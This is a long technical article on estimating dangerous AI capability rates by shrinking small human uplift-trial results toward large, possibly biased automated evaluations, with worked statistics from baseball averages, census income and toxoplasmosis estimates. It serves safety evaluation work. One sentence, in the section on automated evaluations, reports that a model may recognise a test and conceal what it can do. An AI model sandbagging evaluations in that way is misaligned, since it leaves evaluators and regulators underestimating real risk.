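# Combining small human red-team trials with large automated evaluations: when shrinkage toward a biased proxy improves estimates of dangerous AI capabilities

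## Few human trials, many automated runs

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Most of the results come from human trials and automated evaluations. In a human trial, people attempt a dangerous task, or a safe stand-in for it, with a model's help. In an automated evaluation, software gives tasks to the model itself, often thousands of times, and scores the results. Human trials come closer to measuring what the companies want to know, but they are slow and expensive, so they are small. Automated evaluations are large and cheap to repeat, but their results differ from those of human trials by an amount nobody knows in advance.

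Statisticians have studied how to combine a small, trustworthy sample with a large, doubtful one since the 1950s. Their main tool is shrinkage, which moves the small sample's result part of the way toward the large sample's. This makes the estimate less variable but adds some of the large sample's bias. A fairly short calculation is enough to check whether shrinkage lowers the overall error.

### What developers and regulators want to know

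The dangerous-capability rate is the share of attempts at a specified dangerous task, or at a safe stand-in for it, that succeed. The attempts may come from people using a model or from the model alone. Company policies depend on this rate, although they usually express it in words rather than as a number. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with the tools available in 2021. Such a model needs strong safeguards before OpenAI releases it.

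The comparison with other tools matters as much as the success rate. If a third of novices succeed with a model and a third succeed with a search engine, the model has added nothing. Evaluators call the improvement uplift. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose reporting uplift as the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and 5 means a fivefold improvement. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability that warrants the closest scrutiny.

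Regulators have begun to ask for such evidence too. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to run state-of-the-art evaluations of each risk they identify, for example through benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies. Even inconclusive results can have consequences. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Such decisions depend partly on the margin of error around the rate.

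### What a human trial measures and costs

In red-teaming, the loosest form of human test, testers play the attacker and try to get harmful help from a model. Vaccaro and colleagues object that the exercise usually stops once the model produces harmful text, without testing whether a person could act on it, and that reports rarely include what the same testers could have done with ordinary web search.

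An uplift trial addresses both complaints. Researchers randomly assign people to a group that has the model or a control group that has only the internet, give both groups the same task, and count successes. An early example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a condition in which the model does the task alone, because otherwise researchers cannot tell whether the model helped a person or the person merely passed on its answer.

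Most such trials have been small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier trials had as few as 8 to 10 participants; its own had one group of 10 and another of 47. The largest public laboratory trial had 153 participants and ran for eight weeks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). According to METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, that trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. One of METR's researchers helped run it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. A developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so such a trial can rarely inform the release of the model it tests.

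A human trial doesn't directly measure danger in the world either. Participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well, which lowers the rate. Members of the control group may use an AI system at home after hours, which would make uplift look smaller than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, lists this among the hazards of the design. Results also become outdated. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, found that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025.

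For these reasons the target needs a narrow definition. Below, the "true rate" is the rate that a human trial would measure with unlimited participants of the same kind, using the same model under the same conditions. An actual trial gives an unbiased estimate of that rate, but the estimate may still be a poor guide to what a determined group with a newer model could do.

### What an automated evaluation measures and costs

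The simplest automated evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that software can mark. More complex ones give the model tools and a longer task, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a suite of "scalable evaluations" that measure proxies for its thresholds. OpenAI says some of these tests can help rule out a capability, but a high score does not establish that a model has it, so the company also uses expert red-teaming and costly outside tests.

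Building a good benchmark is fairly expensive. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from a biosecurity research organisation, puts the cost at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for an uplift study with enough participants. METR's figures are higher, at about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a wider set of biology tasks. These figures are in the price range of the large laboratory trial. The gap in cost opens when a developer tests the next model, because rerunning the benchmark costs a fraction of the original price, while another human trial needs new participants.

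Keeping runs cheap enough to repeat many times also restricts what an evaluator can test. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) spent about $1,000 on a single run in which an AI agent built and published a phone app, and they cite another project in which writing a compiler cost about $20,000. Nobody repeats such expensive runs hundreds of times. Samples in the thousands come from tasks that are short, precisely specified and easy for software to grade. These features make large samples possible, but they also cause part of the error, because tasks that have them are the least like a novice's weeks in a laboratory.

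An automated score can be too high or too low. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers can train models on any task precise enough to serve as a benchmark, and that test questions leak into training data. Both raise scores without a matching gain in real ability. Scores can also be too low because an agent may fail a task when it meets a rate limit or a faulty web page that a human helper could quickly deal with. SecureBio adds that a standard run often elicits less capability from a model than a motivated user would, and that a model may recognise a test and conceal what it can do. The biology trials of 2026 illustrate the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who were using them, and Hong and colleagues found that models that did very well on benchmarks had no significant effect on whether people completed a laboratory workflow.

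SecureBio suggests that a few good uplift studies could anchor a much larger programme of cheap evaluations. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly suggest using a regression to predict uplift from a model's benchmark scores, with human trials as spot checks. Any such scheme must put automated and human results on a common scale, because a score of 60% on a multiple-choice test does not mean a 60% chance of growing a virus. An evaluator must either choose automated tasks that match the human one or first convert the score into a predicted human success rate.

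### The error of a combined estimate

The true success rate in human trials is p. The human-only estimate, h, is the share of attempts that succeeded in the trial. The proxy estimate, a, is the success rate in the automated runs, on the same scale.

If the whole study were repeated many times with fresh participants and fresh runs, each estimate would have a long-run mean. The variance of an estimate is its average squared distance from that mean, written V_h for h and V_a for a. Its bias is that mean minus the truth, which is zero for h by assumption and b for a, where b is positive if automated runs overstate the human rate and negative if they understate it. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, and it equals the variance plus the square of the bias. It treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size alike, but a safety decision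 may not. SecureBio stresses that a false all-clear is far worse than a false alarm.

For n independent attempts with success rate p, the variance of the observed success rate is p(1 − p)/n. If ten people make four attempts each, the forty attempts are not independent, because a capable person tends to succeed repeatedly, so V_h is larger than the formula gives. The formula can also give too small a variance for 2,000 automated runs on only fifty distinct tasks.

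Shrinkage moves h a fraction w of the way toward a. The combined estimate is

(1 − w)h + wa

and its distance from the truth is (1 − w)(h − p) + w(a − p). On average the first term is zero and the second is wb, so the combined estimate has bias wb. If the two samples are independent of each other, its variance is (1 − w)²V_h + w²V_a. Adding the squared bias gives the mean squared error:

(1 − w)²V_h + w²(V_a + b²)

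With w = 0 this is V_h, the error of the human trial alone. With w = 1 it is V_a + b², the error of the proxy alone. As w rises from zero the first term shrinks and the second grows, and the minimum lies where the derivative, −2(1 − w)V_h + 2w(V_a + b²), is zero. Solving for w gives the best weight:

w = V_h / (V_h + V_a + b²)

At that weight the error is (1 − w)V_h, so w is also the fraction of the human-only error that shrinkage removes. The best weight on the proxy increases as the human trial gets noisier and decreases as the proxy gets more biased. The formula uses only the size of b. An evaluator who also knew its sign would do better to subtract b from a and use the corrected figure.

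The same reasoning applies outside AI. *Design-based composite estimation of small proportions in small domains* (Čiginas, 2022) estimates unemployment in Lithuanian municipalities, starting from the same weight apart from a term for correlation between the two estimates. In that case, h is the estimate from a household survey with few respondents per municipality, and a is a prediction from data such as government registers.

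Any combination improves on the human trials alone if its mean squared error is below V_h. In *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) divide the combined error by the human-only error and ask whether the ratio is less than 1. Under the formula above, it is whenever w is greater than zero and less than twice the best weight. Some weight on the proxy therefore always helps, however large the bias, but with a badly biased proxy the useful range is narrow and close to zero.

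### Forty attempts and 2,000 runs

In a hypothetical trial of 40 independent attempts with a true human success rate of 0.15, V_h is 0.15 × 0.85 / 40, or about 0.0032. The standard error (the square root of the variance) is therefore 5.6 percentage points. The expected count is six successes, but chance alone will take the count below four or above eight in about one trial in four, giving a reported rate under 10 or over 20 percent.

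The developer also has 2,000 automated runs. If their bias is 0.05, they succeed at a rate of about 0.20, and V_a is only 0.00008, so nearly all of the proxy's error comes from its squared bias of 0.0025. The best weight on the proxy is 0.55, and the combined error is about 45 percent of the human-only error. If the bias is 0.15, the squared bias is nine times as large, the best weight falls to 0.12, and the combined error is about 88 percent of the human-only error.

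The table gives errors as percentages of V_h for these and two other values of the bias. The last two columns show the errors for a developer who keeps the weight at 0.55 whatever the bias, and for one who pools all 2,040 attempts as if they were all the same kind, which amounts to a weight of 0.98.

| Bias b | Best weight | Error at best weight | Error at w = 0.55 | Error after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
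| 0 | 0.98 | 2% | 21% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 45% | 45% | 78% |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 76% | 116% | 304% |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | 88% | 235% | 682% |

At the best weight, adding the proxy improves the estimate as much as p(1 − p)/(V_a + b²) additional human attempts would. With a bias of 0.05, the 2,000 runs are worth about 49 attempts, which more than doubles the effective size of the trial. With a bias of 0.15, they are worth between five and six. More runs would add little because they reduce V_a but not b. With a bias of 0.05, an unlimited number would be worth 51 attempts instead of 49.

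This assumes that the bias b is known, but it is not. If a developer assumes a bias of 0.05 and shrinks with a weight of 0.55, the estimate is better than the human trial alone when the true bias is less than about 0.09 in either direction, and worse when it is larger. A more cautious weight of 0.12 still cuts the error to about 78 percent of the human trial's when the bias is 0.05, and it improves on the human trial until the bias reaches roughly 0.22.

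We can estimate b from the data as a − h, but this difference contains all the noise of the human trial. In the example, its standard error is 5.7 percentage points, larger than the 5-point bias it is supposed to detect. Survey statisticians have long known this problem. *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation* (2013), a review of methods for estimating local figures from national surveys, concludes that it is usually impossible to assess the bias for a given area accurately enough. Čiginas notes that, for a single small area, the standard estimate of the proxy's squared error is so unstable that it can be negative. Some methods still choose the weight from the data, giving up some of the gain in exchange for a limit on the loss.

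### Paired proxies, and one rate or many

How precisely a human trial can estimate b depends on whether the two measurements cover the same items. A paired proxy is an automated score for items that humans have also scored. Suppose experts judge 40 attempts, and an automated grader agrees with them on all but two, which it passes and the experts failed. The estimated bias is again 0.05, but its standard error is now about 3.4 points instead of 5.7. Chance variation in who took part in the trial affects both scores equally, so it cancels out when they are compared, leaving only the grader's own mistakes, which the developer can inspect one by one.

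An unpaired proxy comes from different attempts or different tasks, so a developer can compare it with the human result only through averages. A model's own attempts at a task are unpaired with those of novices, even when the task is the same. Benchmarks are even less comparable because their tasks differ too. Much of developers' evidence about dangerous capabilities is unpaired, so the 5.7-point figure applies to it.

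The number of rates also matters. One estimator dominates another if its expected loss is never higher, whatever the truth, and is sometimes lower. For a single rate, the case considered so far, Oberst and colleagues recall the classical result that no combination of the two estimates dominates h. A trial with several tasks yields several rates, and an evaluator can judge the estimates by their total loss, the sum of the squared errors over all K rates. For three or more rates with normally distributed errors, some shrinkage estimators do dominate the human-only estimates in total loss. But the estimate of any individual rate, including the one on which a release decision depends, may still be worse than its human-only estimate.

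## Batting averages and small-town incomes: the first successes of shrinkage

Before the mid-1950s, a statistician who measured several unrelated quantities would estimate each one by its own measurement. In *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, Charles Stein (1956) proved that another method gives a lower total loss on average when there are three or more quantities and the errors are normal. The result holds even if the quantities are unrelated, but it fails for one or two.

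An estimator can easily beat a noisy measurement some of the time. *Understanding Shrinkage Estimators* (Rasmusen, 2021) considers one that ignores the data and always gives 17. Its mean squared error is lower than that of a single observation whenever the true mean lies within one standard deviation of 17, but can be enormous when the true mean is farther away. Rasmusen writes that statisticians were surprised in 1956 by an estimator that had a lower mean squared error than the observations whatever the truth was.

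### The James-Stein estimator

Stein's first result was fairly loose. He showed that a family of shrinkage estimators with two adjustable constants dominates when one constant is small enough and the other large enough, as Brandwein and Strawderman (2012) recount. In 1961 Willard James and Stein gave a simple formula.

Suppose a study produces K independent estimates, h_1 to h_K, with normal errors and the same known variance V. Each has a target, t_i, which must not depend on these data. The targets can all be zero, or they can be rough guesses, or results from a second, biased data set. If S is the sum of the squared distances (h_i − t_i)², the James-Stein estimate is

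t_i + (1 − (K − 2)V/S)(h_i − t_i)

Every estimate therefore moves the same fraction, w = (K − 2)V/S, of the way to its target. If the targets are poor, the measurements lie far from them, so S is large and the estimates hardly move. This prevents the large errors that the estimator that always answers 17 can make.

To see where K − 2 comes from, replace it with an unspecified constant c, so that the weight is cV/S. Write p_i for the true values. The total squared error then has three parts:

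- the squared errors of the raw measurements, which average KV in total;
- a reduction of 2cV/S times the sum of (h_i − p_i)(h_i − t_i);
- an added cost of c²V²/S for moving the estimates.

Normal errors have a useful property: the average of an error multiplied by a smooth function of the measurement equals V times the average slope of that function. Here the function is (h_i − t_i)/S, and its slope is 1/S − 2(h_i − t_i)²/S². Adding the slopes for all K measurements gives K/S − 2/S, because the squared distances sum to S. The 2 appears because S itself changes whenever a measurement changes. The expected total loss is then

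KV − V²(2c(K − 2) − c²) × (average of 1/S)

The bracket is positive for any c between 0 and 2(K − 2), and largest at c = K − 2. With only one or two quantities, no positive c makes it positive. The true values affect the improvement only through the average of 1/S, which is always positive, so they change its size but not its sign.

The improvement can be large or negligible, depending on how accurate the targets are. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, give an upper bound on the total expected loss. If every target is exactly right, this loss falls from KV to 2V. For ten quantities, the bound is about 6.4V instead of 10V if every target misses by one standard error, and 9.3V if every target misses by three.

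The formula overshoots when the measurements happen to fall so close to their targets that S is smaller than (K − 2)V, which makes w greater than 1. A measurement above its target then produces an estimate below it. The positive-part rule fixes this by capping w at 1. Efron and Morris note that the cap lowers the expected total loss further, whatever the true values are.

### Eighteen batters

Few people used the method at first. Efron and Morris recall the statistician John Tukey telling a 1972 meeting that it would reduce error by no more than ten percent in practice. They replied with worked examples, the best known of which comes from baseball.

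A batting average is a success rate, hits divided by at-bats. Efron and Morris took 18 major-league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and used those results to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. The equal numbers of at-bats gave the players roughly equal variances, as the formula requires. Efron and Morris included Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, because they wanted one extreme player, which should make the test harder for shrinkage. With 45 at-bats and a true average of .265, the standard error is .066, a little more than in the hypothetical trial of 40 attempts described earlier.

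The calculation starts with an arcsine transformation, which puts the averages on a scale where each has a variance of about 1 whatever the player's ability. Efron and Morris had no outside guesses, so they used the mean of the 18 players as everyone's target. Estimating the target from the same data uses up one more degree of freedom, so K − 3, or 15, replaces K − 2. The squared distances from the mean add up to about 19, which puts a weight of 15/19, or 0.79, on the group mean. Each player's estimate keeps only about a fifth of its distance from that mean. Shrinking this much is reasonable because chance alone would have produced a sum of about 17 if all 18 players had been equally good.

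On the transformed scale, the raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56, and the shrunken estimates had 5.01, a reduction of 71 percent. The table shows six of the players. Its fourth column gives a version of the estimate that limits how far each average can move.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | James-Stein | With limited movement | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .351 | .346 |
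| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .287 | .222 |
| Swoboda | .244 | .259 | .259 | .230 |
| Rodriguez | .222 | .254 | .254 | .226 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .218 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .194 | .200 |

Shrinkage gave a better prediction for 15 players and a worse one for Clemente, Swoboda and Rodriguez. Swoboda and Rodriguez were below-average hitters that year, and their early figures were nearly right. Clemente's early average was too high, but the formula lowered it so far that the estimate was slightly further from the truth, on the low side.

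The "truth" in this test is noisy too, since Alvis batted only 70 more times. Efron and Morris point out that this noise adds the same amount of error to both methods, so the comparison understates the advantage of shrinkage.

### How the spread of the results sets the weight

Stein's theorem doesn't assume that the players have anything in common. Efron and Morris offer another way to understand the formula that does. Suppose the players' true abilities are themselves draws from a normal distribution around the target, with variance τ² (tau squared). If τ² were known, the best weight on the target would be

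w = V/(V + τ²)

This is the same expression as the best weight for a single rate and a proxy, with τ² in place of the squared bias b² and no sampling error in the target. Unlike b², τ² can be estimated. The measured values vary around the target with variance V + τ², because luck and ability both contribute. Since V is known, subtracting it from the observed variance gives an estimate of τ². Such methods are called empirical Bayes because they estimate the prior distribution from the data.

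This reading also leads to K − 2. Under these assumptions, S divided by V + τ² follows a chi-square distribution with K degrees of freedom, and the reciprocal of such a variable averages 1/(K − 2), so (K − 2)V/S equals the ideal weight on average. For the batters, a weight of 0.79 implies that τ is about half a standard error, or roughly .034 in batting average, which means luck varied about twice as much as ability early in the season.

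A single rate gives only one noisy difference as evidence about the bias, but the noise slowly averages out as the number of rates grows. Efron and Morris's formula for the average risk implies that, with K quantities, the James-Stein estimator achieves (K − 2)/K of the reduction in risk available to someone who knows τ². That is a third of the reduction with three quantities and 80 percent with ten.

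The method's weakness is that it treats an outlier as mostly luck. Efron and Morris warn that, with K quantities, the expected squared error for one of them can reach about K/4 times that of its raw measurement, even though the total is lower. For 18 players, the worst case is 4.6 times. They suggest "limited translation", which shrinks as usual but stops when an estimate has moved a set distance from its measurement. With a limit of 0.68 standard errors, the worst case falls to 1.52 times, and the method keeps 80 percent of the overall reduction in error.

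The full formula moved Clemente's average by 1.56 standard errors, while the limited version stopped at .351, very close to his later .346. The limit worked less well for Munson, who had simply had a bad start, because it held his estimate too close to a misleading .178. His error was the largest in the data under every method, and it was larger with the limit than with full shrinkage. Overall, this limit reduced the total error to about a third of the raw figure. Full shrinkage reduced it slightly more, and a somewhat looser limit did better than either.

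Nothing in the 45 at-bats distinguishes a great hitter from a lucky one. Efron and Morris expected the limit to improve Clemente's estimate because they knew his record from earlier years. An evaluator who finds one task with a much higher success rate than the rest would likewise need outside knowledge of that task to tell capability from luck.

### When the samples differ in size

Most real collections of estimates have unequal variances, so it makes little sense to shrink them all by the same weight. Efron and Morris's second example uses blood tests for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured prevalence was 29 percent above the level expected for its age distribution, but its standard error was 30 points. Their method shrank that excess to 3.5 percent, and the city fell from first place to twelfth. The next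 city, at 21 percent above expectation with a standard error of 4 points, fell only to 19 percent and took first place. Shrinkage toward a common target leaves the ranking unchanged when variances are equal, but when they are unequal it can correct a ranking in which most of the highest and lowest places went to small samples.

Robert Fay and Roger Herriot applied the same idea to incomes at the US Census Bureau. Fay described the work in *Synthetic Estimates for Small Areas* (1979), a volume of workshop papers from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse. The government was distributing money to about 39,500 local authorities, partly based on income per person, and about 15,000 of them had fewer than 500 residents. The 1970 census had asked only a fifth of households about income, so for a place of 100 people the standard error was around 30 percent of the estimate. The Bureau had at first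 replaced the figures for small places with their county averages. That removed the sampling noise, but many of the local figures differed from the county average by far more than chance could explain.

The Fay-Herriot model combines the two sources. As Rao and Molina, in *Small Area Estimation Methods, Applications and Practical Demonstration*, set it out, it has two parts, both on a logarithmic scale:

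- direct estimate = true value + sampling error, with variance V_i
- true value = regression prediction + area effect, with variance τ²

The regression predicts a place's income from the county average and, where they are available, from local house values and tax returns. The area effect is whatever is particular to the place and missing from those records. The sampling variance V_i is about 9 divided by the population, so it differs from place to place. The combined estimate puts a weight of

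w_i = V_i/(V_i + τ²)

on the prediction and the rest on the direct estimate. In the terms used for AI evaluations, the direct estimate corresponds to the human trial and the prediction to a proxy, and τ² measures how badly the proxy predicts.

Fay and Herriot estimated τ² from the gaps between the direct estimates and the predictions. They chose the value at which the squared gaps, each divided by V_i + τ², add up to the number of places minus the number of regression coefficients. If sampling error alone could account for the gaps, they set τ² to zero. The table gives some of their estimates of τ² for places with fewer than 500 residents, and the resulting weights on the prediction for a place of 100 people.

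| State | τ², county income only | Weight on prediction | τ², with house values and tax returns | Weight on prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.036 | 0.71 | 0.017 | 0.84 |
| Kansas | 0.064 | 0.58 | 0.020 | 0.82 |
| North Dakota | 0.072 | 0.56 | 0.004 | 0.96 |
| Nebraska | 0.065 | 0.58 | 0.000 | 1.00 |

A τ² of 0.04 corresponds to a typical prediction error of about 20 percent. Better records lower τ², which raises the weight on the prediction. In North Dakota, a prediction from the county average alone should get just over half the weight, while one from the fuller set of records should get nearly all of it. Rao and Molina give the example of a place of 200 people where V_i and τ² are both 0.045, so the two sources get equal weight and the combined estimate is as accurate as a direct estimate for a place of 400.

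Nebraska's estimate of zero does not mean that the records predicted perfectly, because estimates of τ² are imprecise. The weight depends on these estimates. In the toxoplasmosis data, 36 cities gave a τ² of 0.0122 with a standard error of 0.0041, and Efron and Morris considered values from 0.004 to 0.037 plausible. If V_i and τ² are both 0.045 in every place, the standard error of the estimated τ² is about 0.040 with ten places and 0.006 with 500. With ten places, an evaluator could hardly tell a good set of records from a poor one. Rao and Molina show that the extra error from estimating τ² and the regression coefficients is inversely proportional to the number of areas.

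Fay and Herriot also borrowed Efron and Morris's limit, so no final estimate could lie more than one standard error from the direct one. Even in Nebraska, the final estimate for a place with a surprising local figure still partly reflected that figure.

### The check against later censuses

In 1973 the Census Bureau asked every household in a random sample of places about its 1972 income. Fay compared the results with three sets of estimates from 1970, all updated with the same adjustment factors. For 17 places with fewer than 500 residents, the average error was 28.6 percent for the direct estimates, 31.6 percent for the county averages and 22.0 percent for the combined estimates. For seven places with 500 to 999 residents, the average errors were 19.1, 19.3 and 15.6 percent.

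Shrinkage improved the estimates for some places and worsened them for others. In Bryant Township, South Dakota, the direct estimate was $1,120 per person, the combined estimate $2,158 and the full count $2,412. In Benton, New Hampshire, the direct estimate was 61 percent too high, and shrinkage raised the error to 79 percent. The combined estimate was closer than the direct one in 10 of the 17 smallest places and in five of the seven larger ones. So most of the reduction in average error came from avoiding very large errors.

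The comparison has weaknesses besides its size. Errors in the adjustment factors affected all three methods, and the 1973 count made no allowance for people who didn't report their income, which probably made its figures too low. Fay therefore ran a second, larger check. He sorted places by income on tax returns and combined them into 212 groups of ten, for which the direct estimates were much more reliable. The combined estimates came within 10 percent of the direct figure for 172 groups, and the county averages did so for 111. The Bureau adopted the new estimates for 1974 onward.

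The Bureau later used a Fay-Herriot model to estimate the number of poor school-age children in each US county, and these figures helped to distribute over $7 billion. In a much larger test, reported by Rao and Molina, statisticians compared such estimates for 1990 with that year's census. The average error was 16.4 percent, compared with about 26 percent for two methods that carried forward county patterns from the 1980 census.

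### Two different guarantees

Stein's guarantee holds for any set of true values. Even if the quantities are unrelated and the targets are badly wrong, the expected total loss is still lower. But the guarantee covers only the total. It also requires normal errors with a known variance, so it doesn't carry over unchanged to counts of rare successes.

If the Fay-Herriot model is right and τ² is known, the expected squared error for each place is V_iτ²/(V_i + τ²), which is always less than V_i. This expectation averages over the area effects the place might have had, as well as over samples. But for a town with a particular area effect u, shrinkage makes the expected error larger if u² is greater than V_i + 2τ². When V_i and τ² are both 0.045, this happens if the town's true income is more than 44 percent above the prediction or 31 percent below it. With normally distributed area effects, that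 is about one town in twelve.

If the model is wrong, the proportion could be higher, and the affected towns could have something in common. Suppose tax returns miss most of the income in a few mining towns. The estimate of τ² comes mainly from other places, so it will be too small for these towns, and the model will shrink their estimates too far toward its predictions. This could happen even if the model fit well on average across hundreds of places.

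At the workshop where Fay spoke, Eugene Ericksen raised a related objection to "synthetic" estimates, which apply national averages to the make-up of the local population and use no local measurement of the quantity itself. Such estimates would miss a drug available only in some areas, because age, race and sex are poor predictors of local supply. Ericksen called the shrinking "a decisive liability" for finding areas with unusually high unemployment. This objection applies less to Fay and Herriot's estimates, because they keep the local measurement and limit how far each figure can move. They still pull the figure for a truly exceptional place toward the ordinary, so an agency looking for such places also needs to examine the direct estimates.

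## Many trial results shrunk toward a large biased study

Fay and Herriot had to build their targets from a regression on tax and housing records. A developer with automated evaluations may already have a target for every task in the human trial, because the automated runs also measure each task, precisely but probably with some bias. In 1991 E. J. Green and W. E. Strawderman published a version of the James-Stein estimator for combining two such sets of measurements.

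### Green and Strawderman's estimator

Rosenman, Basse and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators*, set out the 1991 result and extend it. Let h be the list of K human-only estimates, each with variance V_h, and a the matching list of proxy estimates. The combined estimate is

a + (1 − (K − 2)V_h/‖h − a‖²)₊ (h − a)

Here ‖h − a‖² is the sum of the squared gaps between the human and automated results, which is S in the James-Stein formula. The small plus sign caps the weight at 1. Baranchik proved in 1964 that this cap improves the estimator, as *A new perspective on dominating the James-Stein estimator* (2025) recounts.

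Suppose a trial has ten tasks with 40 attempts each, and V_h is 0.0032 as in the earlier example. If the human and automated rates typically differ by 7.6 percentage points, the squared gaps sum to about 0.058. The weight is then 8 × 0.0032/0.058, or 0.44, and every human result moves 44 percent of the way to its automated counterpart.

For three or more tasks, this estimator has lower expected total loss than the human-only results, whatever the biases are. Once the automated runs are finished, a is a list of fixed numbers, and the James-Stein result holds for any fixed targets. The expected loss is therefore lower for every list the automated runs might have produced, so it is also lower on average over all of them, whatever their distribution. The guarantee requires the errors in the human and automated results to be independent, so a developer who adjusted the automated tasks after seeing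 the human results would lose it.

### How the gain fades

Before the cap is applied, the expected gain is proportional to the average of 1/S, as it is for any James-Stein target. Larger biases increase S, so they reduce the gain. Once the bias is much larger than the sampling error, doubling the bias cuts the gain to about a quarter, but the gain never becomes negative.

Precision weighting lacks this protection. It weights each source by the inverse of its sampling variance, so the proxy gets a weight of V_h/(V_h + V_a) however far its results lie from the human ones. This weight is best if the proxy has no bias. But when the proxy study is large, the weight is close to 1, so nearly all of the squared bias enters the combined estimate's mean squared error.

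The table compares the two methods for ten tasks, each with 40 human attempts, 2,000 automated runs and a true human success rate of 0.15. The bias is the same for every task, and the calculation assumes that all errors are normally distributed. Figures are percentages of the total loss from using the human trials alone. The last column gives the error at the best weight, which only someone who knew the bias could choose.

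| Bias in each task | Green and Strawderman | Precision weighting | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 56% | 77% | 45% |
| 0.10 | 83% | 299% | 76% |
| 0.15 | 92% | 665% | 88% |
| 0.30 | 98% | 2,620% | 97% |

Green and Strawderman's estimator has about seven times the error of precision weighting if the proxy is unbiased, though both errors are small. If the bias is 30 points, precision weighting has 26 times the error of using the human trials alone.

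The gain depends on the sum of the squared biases, so one badly biased proxy can remove most of it. If nine of the ten proxies are unbiased and the tenth is off by 30 points, the total error is about 82 percent of the human-only figure, compared with 14 percent if all ten are unbiased. Rosenman and colleagues suggest two possible remedies but leave both for future work. An analyst could use outside information to guess which proxies are worst and shrink less toward those, or could use only the trial result wherever it differs from the proxy by more than some threshold.

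A bias that all the tasks share is easier to handle. The developer can subtract the average gap between the automated and human results from every automated result, then shrink toward the corrected figures. This uses one degree of freedom, so K − 3 replaces K − 2. In the ten-task example, this method reduces the total error to about a third of the human-only error or less, however large the shared bias is. Automated runs that rank the tasks well are therefore useful even if they badly overstate every rate.

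*Data enriched linear regression* (Chen, Owen and Shi, 2013) addresses a similar problem at Google. The company paid a small panel of consumers, chosen by probability sampling, to share data on their internet and television viewing. It had a second, potentially much larger panel of people who had opted in. The K quantities in this paper are regression coefficients, and its method can likewise leave the overall level free while pulling the other coefficients together.

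They also compared the Stein-type formula with new methods that adjust the weight for different combinations of coefficients. In simulations with 1,000 observations in the small sample, 10,000 in the large one and no bias, they divided each method's error by the lowest error their approach could reach if the true bias and variances were known. With ten coefficients, the ratio was 3.2 for the small sample alone, 2.4 for the Stein-type formula and 1.15 for the best new method. In a second design, the ratios were 4.8, 1.7 and 1.2. The Stein-type formula is safe but fairly cautious. With five or more coefficients, the new methods had lower error than the small sample alone at every level of bias tried, and the more aggressive ones gained a lot at low bias while losing little at high bias.

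Chen and colleagues call the benefit a small-sample phenomenon because a biased data set is worth at most a fixed number of extra observations. The limit of 51 attempts in the earlier example would add only 13 percent to a trial of 400 attempts. At Google, the most useful improvements came when analysts divided the data into specific groups of consumers. Evaluators who divide a human trial into many tasks similarly have few observations for each one.

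### When some results are noisier than others

Green and Strawderman's formula requires equal variances. In *Improved estimation for multiple means with heterogeneous variances*, Green, Strawderman and colleagues (2005) offered foresters two versions for unequal variances. The first measures each gap in standard errors and gives every result the same weight. It guarantees an improvement in precision-weighted loss, which counts squared error less for noisier results. The second guarantees an improvement in ordinary total loss, but by moving the most precise results furthest toward the proxy, although they need the least adjustment. In their simulations, the first version was apparently better even under ordinary loss, which surprised them.

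Rosenman and colleagues derived their estimators in a more systematic way, using Stein's unbiased risk estimate. This is a formula that estimates an estimator's expected loss from the data, without knowing the truth. Suppose an estimator changes each human result h_i, with variance V_i, by an amount g_i. For normal errors, the expected total loss equals the average of

ΣV_i + Σg_i² + 2Σ(V_i × slope of g_i)

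where Σ means the sum over all K results and the slope is the rate at which g_i changes as h_i changes. The last term follows from the same property of normal errors that produced K − 2 in the James-Stein formula. The true values do not appear anywhere, so an analyst can calculate this quantity for many possible weights and choose the weight that minimises it.

If every result moves the same fraction w of the way to its proxy, g_i is −w(h_i − a_i) and its slope is −w. The estimated loss is then

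ΣV_i − 2wΣV_i + w²Σ(h_i − a_i)²

and it is lowest at

w = ΣV_i/Σ(h_i − a_i)²

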